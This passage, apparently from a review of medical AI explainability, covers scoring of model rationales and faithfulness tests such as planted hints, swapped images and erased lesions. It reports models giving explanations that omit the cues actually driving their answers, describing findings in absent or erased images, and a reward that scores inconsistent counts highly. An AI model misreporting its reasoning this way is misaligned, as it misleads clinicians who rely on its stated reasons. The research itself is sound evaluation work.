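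Reinforcement learning then gives an answer in a valid format 1 point for being correct and 0.5 for agreeing with the model's own counts. Suppose a question asks which of four horizontal bands has the most tumour nuclei, and the true counts are 0, 8, 28 and 10. A model that reports 0, 4, 7 and 36 and chooses the fourth band earns 0.5, because its answer is wrong but matches its counts. With the same counts, choosing the third band earns 1. A model that reports 0, 0, 5 and 0 and chooses the third band earns 1.5, although most of its counts are far off.

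So this reward doesn't check the measurements directly either. The experiments suggest that combining its two parts still helps:

| Reward | Correct answers | Counts within tolerance | Answer agrees with own counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 70% | 44% | 94% |
| Correct answer only | 72% | 43% | 92% |
| Agreement only | 69% | 41% | 98% |
| Both | 75% | 47% | 99% |

A count is within tolerance if it is off by no more than 10% or one cell, whichever is larger. The differences between rows are mostly small, but in the second row the answers improved slightly while their agreement with the stated evidence got slightly worse. This is a reason for caution about systems that reward only the final answer.

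Zhang and colleagues tested ASPECT on PathoVernier, a set of 759 questions about cell numbers that four pathologists had reviewed. ASPECT answered 75% correctly, compared with 63% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 37% for its own base model. However, its correct answers often relied on wrong counts. Among correct answers with complete counts, 49% of ASPECT's counts were outside the tolerance, compared with 68% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 85% for the base model.

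Patho-R1 scored 22% on PathoVernier. It never supplied a complete set of counts in the required format, so its low score may partly reflect trouble following the instructions. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the images, most of the accuracy ASPECT had gained from training disappeared, which is good evidence that the gain depends on the tissue shown.

The mistakes are also easier to identify than those in an ordinary rationale. The counts of 0, 4, 7 and 36 come from a real ASPECT answer. Their total of 47 tumour nuclei was close to the true total of 46, but most of the nuclei were placed in the wrong band. A pathologist could find this error by counting the nuclei in one strip of the image.

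As with any chain-of-thought, the counts can agree with the answer without having produced it. The study did not test whether changing the counts changes the answer.

ASPECT also works only on image patches between 51 and 128 micrometres wide. The slide described at the start of this section would contain about 30,000 patches of even the largest size, and the model has no way to select the relevant ones. It measures only the number and location of a few cell types. Nuclear pleomorphism or invasion into the surrounding tissue would need a different kind of measurement, and experts would first have to agree on how to mark these features.

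## Scoring a rationale against experts' reasons

A developer who changes a generator needs to know whether its rationales have improved, but there are usually too many to read. The standard approach is to compare each rationale with what an expert wrote or would accept. A program can count the words the two texts share, a labeller can check whether they cite the same clinical evidence, or a clinician or another language model can rate the rationale directly.

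### Counting shared words

BLEU, the best-known overlap score, comes from machine translation. It measures how many runs of words in the generated text also occur in the reference. If $p_n$ is the share of matching runs of $n$ words, $c$ the length of the generated text and $r$ the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\big(1, e^{1-r/c}\big)\Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\Big)^{1/N}$$

The first factor penalises text that is shorter than the reference.

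Suppose the radiologist's sentence for the example film is "The dense consolidation in the right lower lobe is compatible with pneumonia." A generator writes the same twelve words, except that it puts "left" for "right". Eleven of the twelve words match, so BLEU-1 is 0.92. The change also breaks two of the 11 pairs, three of the 10 triples and four of the nine runs of four words, which gives a BLEU-4 of

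$$\Big(\tfrac{11}{12}\cdot\tfrac{9}{11}\cdot\tfrac{7}{10}\cdot\tfrac{5}{9}\Big)^{1/4} = 0.73$$

Another generator writes "Pneumonia is likely because of the airspace opacity at the right base." Most radiologists would take this to mean much the same as the reference. But only five of its twelve words match, and its BLEU-4 is 0 because it shares no run of three words with the reference. The sentence that points to the healthy lung scores much higher. It would also score far above the three models that Kayser and colleagues tested in 2022, which had BLEU-4 scores between 0.024 and 0.047.

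The related scores METEOR and BERTScore penalize paraphrase less. METEOR accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of the words. Neither solves the problem of "left" and "right". Kayser and colleagues point out that these scores give most words about the same weight, although a single wrong word for the location can make a rationale clinically incorrect.

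A reference rationale is also only one of many good answers. Sharma and colleagues used a clinical version of BERTScore to compare different radiologists' spoken reasoning about the same film, and the average similarity was only 0.35. Some of the difference reflects disagreement about the film, but the radiologists' explanations also differed in order, detail and style.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, compared five overlap and similarity scores with expert ratings. The experts rated the reasoning of 12 language models on 500 difficult medical questions without images. The correlations between the scores and the expert ratings ranged from −0.17 to 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. The model with the lowest expert rating had the highest BERTScore.

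### Checking the clinical evidence

Kayser and colleagues designed the CLEV score (short for clinical evidence) to ignore wording. CheXbert, the labeller they had used to build their dataset, reads both the generated rationale $\hat{e}_i$ and the radiologist's sentence $e_i$ and lists the evidence labels in each. If $E$ stands for that list, the score is the share of exact matches:

$$\text{CLEV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[E(\hat{e}_i) = E(e_i)\big]$$

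CLEV would probably make the same mistakes as BLEU on the two sentences above. The sentence with the wrong lung mentions a consolidation, as the reference does, so it would get full score. The paraphrase mentions an "airspace opacity", which CheXbert would probably label as lung opacity rather than consolidation, so it would score zero.

A generator can also score well on CLEV without using the film. About 77% of the reference rationales cite only lung opacity, so a generator that always cites only lung opacity should score about 77. TieNet scored 78.0, DPT 74.9 and RATCHET 74.7. With around 500 rationales per model, chance alone could move a score by three or four points, so none of the three models clearly beat such a generator. TieNet had the highest CLEV score but the lowest rating from a clinician. Kayser and colleagues suspect that it wrote generic sentences about opacities.

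About 15% of the references have no evidence label, and Rio-Torto and colleagues note that an uninformative rationale counts as correct for these because CheXbert finds no evidence label in either text. They later revised the score so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

### Asking a clinician

Kayser and colleagues had a single clinician rate explanations for 50 chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis and four explanations in random order, one from the original report and one from each of the three models. The clinician, who did not know which was which, rated how well each one explained the diagnosis given the X-ray, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

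| Source of the explanation | Clinician's rating | Rated at least as high as the radiologist's | CLEV | BLEU-4 (out of 100) | BERTScore (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 3.20 | | | | |
| RATCHET | 2.90 | 48% | 74.7 | 4.7 | 77.6 |
| DPT | 2.66 | 48% | 74.9 | 2.4 | 77.3 |
| TieNet | 2.60 | 40% | 78.0 | 3.5 | 78.0 |

Both CLEV and BERTScore ranked the clinician's least favourite model first. BLEU-4 ranked the clinician's favourite first but reversed the other two. Three models are too few to tell which score best matches the clinician's ranking.

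The radiologists' own sentences scored only 3.20, mainly because the clinician disagreed with them and partly because some referred to earlier scans. The low rating therefore partly reflects how often two doctors disagree, so 3.20 is a more realistic target for the models than 5.

How far the models are from that target is uncertain. If the ratings varied by about one point from film to film, each average could be off by nearly 0.3, which is as large as the gap between RATCHET and the radiologists. A second clinician might also have ranked the models differently.

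Sharma and colleagues ran a much larger blind comparison on 300 films, half of them normal. Three senior radiologists gave separate marks from 1 to 5 for completeness, factual accuracy, location, and whether the conclusions followed from the findings. Radiologists' recorded reasoning averaged 4.81 overall, compared with 4.14 for GPT 5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma 1.5 and 3.89 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Scoring location separately reveals the error that BLEU and CLEV miss. GPT 5.2 averaged 3.79 for location and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.50, compared with 4.88 for the radiologists. Both models did worse on films with disease, where the side matters most, averaging 3.42 and 2.96 respectively. MedGemma, a smaller model trained on medical data, did better on those films than on normal ones.

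The human text also scored far higher here than in 2022. The raters and scales were different, but these radiologists had also set out to explain a film in full, whereas the 2022 sentences came from reports written for other doctors.

Sharma and colleagues score a rationale's conclusions for "causal support". The score rewards text such as "sharp costophrenic angles, so no effusion" (fluid would blunt these corners of the lungs) and penalises text that contradicts itself. Despite its name, it does not test whether the rationale is faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis, because a model can write a consistent argument for a diagnosis it reached in another way.

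### Language models as judges

Expert rating is slow. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the experts took about 62 hours to score the answers to the 500 questions, while GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes. Many researchers therefore use a language model as a judge, which receives a rationale with instructions and returns a score.

Most judges also receive reference text. In *UR²-MLLM* (2026), GPT-4o scores chest X-ray reasoning on five dimensions, including whether the reasoning is medically sensible and whether the conclusion can be traced back to it. The reference is the radiologist's report, so the judge can't confirm a finding that the report leaves out. For PathReasoner-R1, the pathology model, Jiang and colleagues told the judge that an expert pathologist had written the reference reasoning, although GPT-4o had written it. Their instructions set a scale from 1 to 5, so PathReasoner-R1's score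 of 2.54 for agreement falls between "weak" and "partial" alignment.

The judge in Zhou and colleagues' study agreed with experts much more closely when it had an expert's step-by-step reasoning to compare against. Without this reference, it gave all 12 models between 0.82 and 0.91 out of 1, where experts gave 0.45 to 0.76, and its scores barely correlated with theirs (0.01 to 0.27). With it, the correlation was strong (0.68 to 0.87). But experts first had to write out the reasoning for every question, so the method saves time only when developers reuse the questions for many models.

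#### Judges that pass wrong answers

A model judge can pass a bad answer even when it is given the correct diagnosis. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had four models judge 142 rare-disease answers that physicians had failed. The judges were given the case, the marking scheme and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of the answers, Llama-3.1-8B passed 89%, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, passed every answer for which it returned a valid score. The judges gave full marks to one answer whose reasoning was on the right track, mentioning signs of a blockage at the stomach's outlet, but whose final diagnosis was a blockage further down.

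All four are small models by current standards. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 replies in medical conversations with key details removed. The judges rated 66% to 84% of the replies as handling the missing details properly. One independent clinician accepted 52% and another 70%, so how lenient the judges look depends on which clinician they are compared with. The judges also tended to favour models from their own company.

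#### Agreement beyond chance

In *PathOPEN*, Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two judges that receive the image, using questions about tissue images. Pathologists had written wrong but plausible answers, and other pathologists rated how close each one came to being right. The judges' ratings hardly agreed with theirs. One judge, InternVL3.5-38B, took serious errors for subtle ones, which makes it poorly suited to checking plausible rationales. Of its ratings, 43% were near misses, compared with about 15% for the pathologists.

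Naeem and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned scores at random in their usual proportions. Kappa was below 0.26 in all 24 comparisons and averaged 0.14 for one judge and 0.11 for the other. Only one pathologist rated each answer, so agreement between pathologists could not be measured.

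The correction matters when nearly all the scores are the same. Suppose two raters each give full marks to 98 of 100 answers but mark down different ones. They agree on 96 answers, but they would be expected to agree on 96.08 by chance, so kappa is −0.02. Similarly, when the other judge rated whether PathOPEN's yes/no questions required the image, it matched the pathologists 95.2% of the time, but kappa (weighted by the size of each disagreement) was −0.02. The high agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the judge could spot a bad item.

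Agreement can be much better on a narrower task. In *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark for pathology diagnosis, a pathologist graded 297 answers without seeing the automatic grades. The pathologist's grades and the automatic ones matched exactly for 80.5% of the answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.76, and the automatic grades were stricter on average.

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with radiologists on whole reports. The judges' counts of invented and missing findings matched the radiologists' fairly well, but agreement was lower for rarer errors such as a wrong location. When a report had several omissions, the judges usually missed some. A judge trained on experts' scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with them, compared with 0.46 for the best untrained judge, but its correlation was only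 0.19 on a different collection.

Disagreement between a language-model judge and physicians doesn't always mean the judge is wrong, because physicians also disagree with each other. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.47 to 0.71 between judges and physicians for complex reasoning, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), reasoning scores from a jury of language models had a correlation of 0.66 with expert panels' scores, compared with 0.31 for a second human panel, which rescored only 30 cases. A good judge may therefore be about as reliable as another doctor, but that is a modest standard, and developers need to check the judge's reliability for each new task.

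### Breaking the score into a checklist

Asking smaller questions can make ratings more consistent. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the available marking schemes in October 2026. They divide clinical reasoning into six parts: summarising the patient's problem, following it over time, weighing alternative diagnoses and treatments, expressing the right amount of uncertainty, responding when a key fact changes, and giving a faithful account of the reasoning. No scheme covered all six. Their review concerns written patient records, but their advice on scoring also applies to images, although the part about time matters less when a rationale covers a single film.

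They recommend yes-or-no items, and separate scores for how much a text covers and how much of it is right. *OpenMedReason* (2026) already does something similar for medical images. A language model turns the reference reasoning into a checklist of items about perception, medical knowledge and inference. For each of these three groups $a$, the score multiplies the share of items the text addresses by the share of those it gets right:

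$$\text{TraceScore} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{a} \text{Presence}_a \cdot \text{Correctness}_a$$

Suppose the checklist for the example film has three perception items (a consolidation, on the right, in the lower lobe), one knowledge item and one inference item. A text that gets the other four right but puts the consolidation on the left scores $(2/3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.89$. A reader can now find the mistake, but the total still looks excellent.

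Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo would deal with this by giving important items more weight and capping the total when a rationale fails an item that affects safety. If naming the wrong side capped the total at 0.3, for example, the same text would score 0.3 however good the rest was. Deciding in advance which errors deserve a cap requires clinical judgement for each case. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a radiology benchmark, divides that work by having GPT-5.2 draft a marking scheme for each case, with the side of the body as a separate entry, and having clinicians correct it.

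In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), a breast radiologist marked the model's reasoning in 20 cases without knowing the true diagnosis. The radiologist judged separately whether the model had interpreted each finding correctly, whether it had combined the findings logically, and whether the final BI-RADS category followed from them. Twenty cases and one reader give only a rough estimate of quality, but the separate marks show where an argument fails.

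### High scores for an unfaithful rationale

Comparing a model's rationale with a reference works best when the model's diagnosis is right. A radiologist's sentence about pneumonia doesn't show how a model should explain a mistaken diagnosis of oedema, so researchers usually leave such cases out, as Kayser and colleagues did for their automatic scores. Rio-Torto and colleagues also required the evidence labels to match before they measured similarity to the radiologist's text, so the published similarity score for one version of their system covers only 128 of its 1,038 rationales (12%).

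Even on correct diagnoses, all these methods assess the plausibility or correctness of the explanation. For example, the generator for the classifier that diagnosed pneumonia from the lettering in the corner of the film might write "The dense consolidation in the right lower lobe is compatible with pneumonia", matching the reference word for word and citing the right evidence. A clinician would approve of this rationale, and it would pass every item on the checklist about the film. A faithful rationale that cited the lettering would score badly on every method. Developers who choose between models by these scores will therefore prefer a model whose rationales don't mention the shortcut.

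A better judge or a longer checklist would still not show how the classifier reached its answer, because neither the text nor the film records it. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo found that faithfulness was the least covered of their six parts, with only one clinical study testing it directly. They argue that measuring it requires an experiment on the model.

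## Testing faithfulness by changing the image or the question

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing one thing in the input and observing what happens to the diagnosis. Such tests are necessary because training a generator to imitate radiologists, the standard method, does not make its rationales faithful.

### Why imitation does not secure faithfulness

Radiologists recognise a pneumothorax (air around the lung) mainly by the pleural line, the thin edge of a lung that has pulled away from the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, which is usually much easier to see on an X-ray than the pleural line.

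In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid the poorer performance on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

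The gap alone doesn't prove that the classifier used the drain, because films with a drain also had more reliable labels. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found further evidence that classifiers use drains. They detected pneumothorax less well in one sex than the other, but the difference was no longer significant once the data were balanced for drains. The shortcut isn't inevitable, though, since the classifier in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) did about as well on films without tubes as on films with them.

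A generator that explains a classifier's diagnoses can be trained on radiologists' sentences. Radiologists cite the pleural line as evidence of pneumothorax rather than a chest drain, since a drain only shows that someone has already made the diagnosis. For a film showing both, the reference sentence might be "The pleural line at the right apex is consistent with pneumothorax." Two classifiers could give the same diagnosis for every training film, one based on the line and the other on the drain. The generator would be trained to produce the same sentence for both, although the sentence would give the real basis for only the first classifier's diagnosis.

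A generator with access to the classifier's features can still give unfaithful reasons, because it can draw on features that the diagnosis ignores. The problem is worse when the diagnosis is wrong. If the lung has re-expanded but the chest drain is still in place, a classifier that relies on the drain will report a pneumothorax, and the generator may well describe a pleural line that isn't there.

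Rio-Torto and colleagues conclude that models trained on human-written explanations produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. This is slightly too strong, because the sentence about the pleural line would be faithful if the classifier happened to rely on that line. Training a model to imitate human explanations doesn't ensure this, so researchers have to test for it.

### Changing one cue at a time

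The basic test has four steps:

1. Choose a cue that might influence the diagnosis, such as the drain.
2. Make two versions of the input that differ only in this cue, for example by erasing the drain from a copy of the film.
3. Run the model on both and record whether the diagnosis changes.
4. Check whether the rationale gives the cue as a reason.

| | The rationale cites the cue | The rationale omits the cue |
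|---|---|---|
| **The diagnosis changes** | The rationale reports a real influence, though it may leave out others | The rationale leaves out a real influence, so the reasons it does give need checking |
| **The diagnosis stays the same** | The model may not have used the cue, or other evidence may have been enough without it | The test found no fault, but a different cue might have influenced the diagnosis |

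Erasing part of an image can also leave traces that affect the diagnosis, so a careful test includes a control edit that erases a similar area elsewhere. Adding a cue is often easier than removing one. Many researchers plant a hint, such as a sentence that recommends a particular answer, because they know it has no medical value and can easily check whether the rationale mentions it.

All these tests change the model's input. Basu (2026) points out in *Position, Not Provenance* that whether the diagnosis depends on the model's written reasoning is a separate question. Answering it requires editing the reasoning itself.

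### Planted hints

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) asked six vision-language models questions about chest X-rays and made controlled changes to the text or the image. They scored the models' chain-of-thought for clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether an explanation acknowledges what influenced it) and confidence calibration.

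In the study by Moll and colleagues, the proprietary models scored 25.0% for attribution and the open-source models 1.4%. Their scores for clinical fidelity were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Some open-source models were as accurate as the proprietary ones, so comparing only their answers would not have revealed the difference in attribution. Changing the text affected the explanations more than changing the image did. A model could also acknowledge a planted cue without grounding its explanation in the image.

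Four radiologists checked the automatic scoring, and Moll and colleagues measured their agreement with it using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two raters rank everything in the same order and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Agreement was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. All three values were within the range of agreement among the radiologists. This is reassuring for attribution, but for confidence it means that some of the radiologists hardly agreed with each other either.

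#### Acknowledging a hint and following it anyway

A model can mention a misleading hint and still follow it, as Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond What They Say* using everyday images and simple shapes. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly named the colour of a polygon in all 50 scenes when given no hints. When the researchers added marks to the image that suggested a wrong colour, the model chose that colour in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation didn't mention the marks. When they also added a misleading sentence, it chose the wrong colour in 49 scenes, and in 43 of those its explanation mentioned at least one of the hints.

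A score based only on disclosure would be much better in the second condition, even though the model made more mistakes. The disclosure was also partial, since 35 of the 49 explanations mentioned the sentence but not the marks.

#### What silence means

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 written medical questions. The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that this answer was correct. These are the results for GPT-5.4, the newest of their three models:

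| | Fabricated claim | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested wrong answer | 21% | 49% |
| Response didn't mention the added sentence | 52% | 87% |
| Chose the wrong answer, among responses that didn't mention it | 2% | 61% |

(The last two rows cover a subset of 1,153 questions.)

When GPT-5.4's written reasons didn't mention the fabricated claim, the model had nearly always rejected the suggested answer, so the omission was mostly harmless. But the model had usually followed the assertion when its reasons left it out. Researchers therefore need to check the model's answer before treating an omission as a fault.

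The full reasoning is available for the other two models, and it mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, far more often than their final responses did. But companies usually withhold the full reasoning of frontier models, so a clinician would have only the less informative text.

### Replacing or removing the image

Researchers can plant hints to reveal influences that shouldn't affect a model's answer. They can also remove the image, which should be the most important evidence. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the visual findings in its rationale.

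Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, did this with three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked 400 questions from four medical benchmarks, each with the right image, a plain grey one, and a random one from the same benchmark. A program looked for visual claims in the rationale, such as "irregular" or "visible", that weren't already in the question. The main measure is the hallucinated visual reasoning rate:

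$$\text{HVRR} = P(\text{the rationale makes a visual claim and } a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Here $a_{\text{real}}$ is the answer with the right image and $a_{\text{shuffled}}$ the answer with the random one.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Makes a visual claim | Makes a claim, answer unchanged (HVRR) | Answer unchanged, among responses with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 57% | 68% | 38% | 55% |
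| Reinforcement learning on text questions | 56% | 74% | 40% | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning on image questions | 59% | 70% | 43% | 61% |

Training on image questions gave the highest accuracy but also the highest rate of responses that made visual claims while the answer stayed unchanged. In one example, the researchers replaced a CT scan with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. The version trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, then described the liver's size and shape as apparently normal. The version trained on images gave no definite answer.

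However, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the image. If half the correct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model that read images perfectly would still give the same answer after about half of all random swaps, because the correct answer would be the same for both images. Rates of 53% to 61% are therefore weaker evidence that a model ignored the images than they seem. They are hard to interpret exactly, because many swaps also change the body part, and then the right response is that the question can't be answered from the image.

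#### Swapping in the opposite diagnosis

A better test controls what the new image shows. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced each film with another patient's film, once with the same label for the finding the question asked about and once with the opposite label. Four systems changed about half of their correct answers when the label was opposite and 18% to 26% when it was the same, so the finding influenced their answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% when the label was opposite and 13.6% when it was the same, so its answers hardly depended on whether the film showed the finding.

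*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) describes a similar test that included 432 films with a pneumothorax and 432 without. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered "no" for all 864, but their explanations still sounded as though they were based on the films. For one patient with a pneumothorax, HuatuoGPT-Vision reported well-expanded lungs, no air outside them, and no shift of the structures in the middle of the chest.

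Kale and Bajwa then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, which could detect pneumothorax from the networks' internal numbers. The networks had therefore extracted some information about the pneumothorax, even though they wrote that there was none. A probe can't show whether a network uses that information, but this result does rule out the simplest explanation for what the networks wrote, that the finding was lost in the image encoder.

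#### Descriptions of images that don't exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking them about images that were not supplied. On average, each model confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. On six standard benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without images, which is consistent with the no-image results for pathology models that led to PathBind.

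Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat the frontier models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A model can therefore achieve high accuracy and write a convincing rationale without using the X-rays.

The wording of the test also affects the results. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess. Tests that use this wording will underestimate how many questions a model can answer from the text alone.

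### Consistent answers that don't need the image

Developers often test reliability by rewording a question and checking that the answer stays the same. The easiest way for a model to pass is to ignore the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) therefore also tested the model with the chest X-ray removed. They called an answer "Dangerous" if neither change altered it.

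When LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, was tested on PadChest, a Spanish collection, rewording the questions changed only 1.5% of its answers, but 98.5% of its answers were Dangerous. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the correct answer was "yes" for 81% of the questions. The model could have used the film to reach "yes" and also defaulted to "yes" without it. Its probabilities did shift when the film was missing, but not enough to change the answer. On a smaller set with balanced answers, 65% were Dangerous.

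The effect of training for consistency is more worrying. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma to give the same answer to different wordings, adjusting either five layers or all 34. Only a consistent answer can count as Dangerous, so the total number of Dangerous answers would tend to rise with consistency anyway. A fairer comparison looks only at the consistent answers, here on the balanced set of 98 questions:

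| Version of MedGemma | Questions where rewording changed the answer | Consistent answers that stayed the same without the film |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 25 of 56 (45%) |
| Five layers trained | 20.4% | 57 of 78 (73%) |
| All layers trained | 4.1% | 77 of 94 (82%) |

The trained versions were more consistent, but a larger share of their consistent answers didn't depend on the film. The study tested only the answers, not the rationales, but a rationale that described the film to justify one of these answers would deserve little trust.

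### Erasing only the finding

Removing the whole image changes everything at once. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, changed only the finding. They used inpainting, which fills a region with artificial tissue, to erase lesions from 219 colonoscopy images, X-rays and other scans. In a control copy of each image, they filled a region of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. The main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap:

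$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

"Denied" means the model answered that the finding was absent or declined to decide. A model scores 1 if its answer depends entirely on the lesion, and 0 if it always gives the same answer or reacts only to traces of editing.

The researchers tested nine commercial models from 2026, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. All were right on more than 80% of the images with lesions, but they still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a gap of 0.470. When shown a blank grey image, all nine models asked for a better one and none reported a finding. They were given the option to ask, so this result isn't directly comparable with the late-2025 tests. However, it shows that a model can pass a blank-image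 test and still report lesions that have been erased.

Some erasures left visible signs of disease. Specialists who didn't know which images were edited accepted only 20 of 36 erased images as free of the finding. The nine models still reported it 43% of the time on those 20, so poor editing can't explain the whole effect. The surrounding tissue or the question may also have suggested a lesion. For erased polyps, models reported a finding 27% of the time when the question mentioned a polyp and 52% when it asked about any abnormality, although a few of those images may have contained a different abnormality.

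Results on edited images may also not carry over to unedited ones. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on images with erased lesions, and it then reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions in the test as present. But on unedited pairs of colonoscopy images from the same patient, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than before the training.

### Removing facts from a written case

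It is easier to delete a finding from a paragraph than from an X-ray. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 medical exam questions, each with a description of a patient and five possible answers. The models had to explain their answers and list the clinical concepts behind them. The researchers used three measures:

- **Explanation stability:** they asked each question ten times and calculated the average similarity between the explanations.
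- **Causal faithfulness:** they removed each cited concept from the question in turn and counted how often the answer changed.
- **Perturbation stability:** they reworded the question three times without changing the facts and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

One case was a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed blood vessel at the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts. Removing the facial features didn't change its answer, but removing the heart defect did. Three of the five removals changed the answer, for a causal faithfulness score of $3/5 = 0.60$. Two of the three rewordings left the answer unchanged, for a perturbation stability of $2/3 = 0.67$.

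Across all the models, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Causal faithfulness averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach the right answer through a shortcut and then justify it with plausible medical language.

These results may have less worrying explanations. A typical exam case contains several clues to the same disease, so a doctor who honestly cited one of them could still make the diagnosis if it were removed. Easier questions did have lower scores, which fits this explanation. Wrong answers may also be less stable, so that almost any edit could change them. Causal faithfulness was higher where a model's answers to the same question varied more (the correlation with consistency was −0.466), as random variation would produce. Deleting an irrelevant detail as a control would show how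 much of the score comes from this instability.

It is also unclear what the researchers removed in the newborn case. Two of the three concepts that counted as causal were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism (low parathyroid hormone), which are conclusions about the patient and don't appear among the findings in the printed summary.

The study shows that a cited concept often isn't necessary for the answer. The other 77% of concepts weren't necessarily false reasons, because redundant clues can make the score too low, as Bolla and colleagues acknowledge.

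### Is an omitted cue a false reason?

No short rationale can list everything that influenced a diagnosis. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests with planted hints therefore count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They gave language models general reasoning questions with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When the hint changed a small model's answer, the model's chain-of-thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time.

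Zaman and Srivastava then let the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single explanations often leave the hint out for lack of space. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach about the same figure, since $1 - 0.87^{16} = 0.89$, and a clinician normally gets one rationale, not 16. For the two subtler kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly helped the small models. The language model used to judge whether a hint was mentioned was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

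The distinction itself is still important in medicine, and a second edit can often settle which case applies. Take two invented classifiers that both give a film a pneumothorax probability of 0.90 and come with the rationale "The pleural line at the right apex is consistent with pneumothorax":

| | Original film | Drain erased | Pleural line erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
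| Classifier B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

The drain influenced both classifiers, but neither rationale mentions it. Classifier A's rationale still gives the main reason correctly, while classifier B's gives a reason that had almost no effect on the diagnosis. Erasing only the drain would reveal the omission in both cases, but researchers would also have to erase the pleural line to find that B's stated reason is false. If neither erasure alone had much effect, each cue might be enough without the other, and the researchers would have to erase both together to find out.

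## Testing faithfulness by editing the rationale

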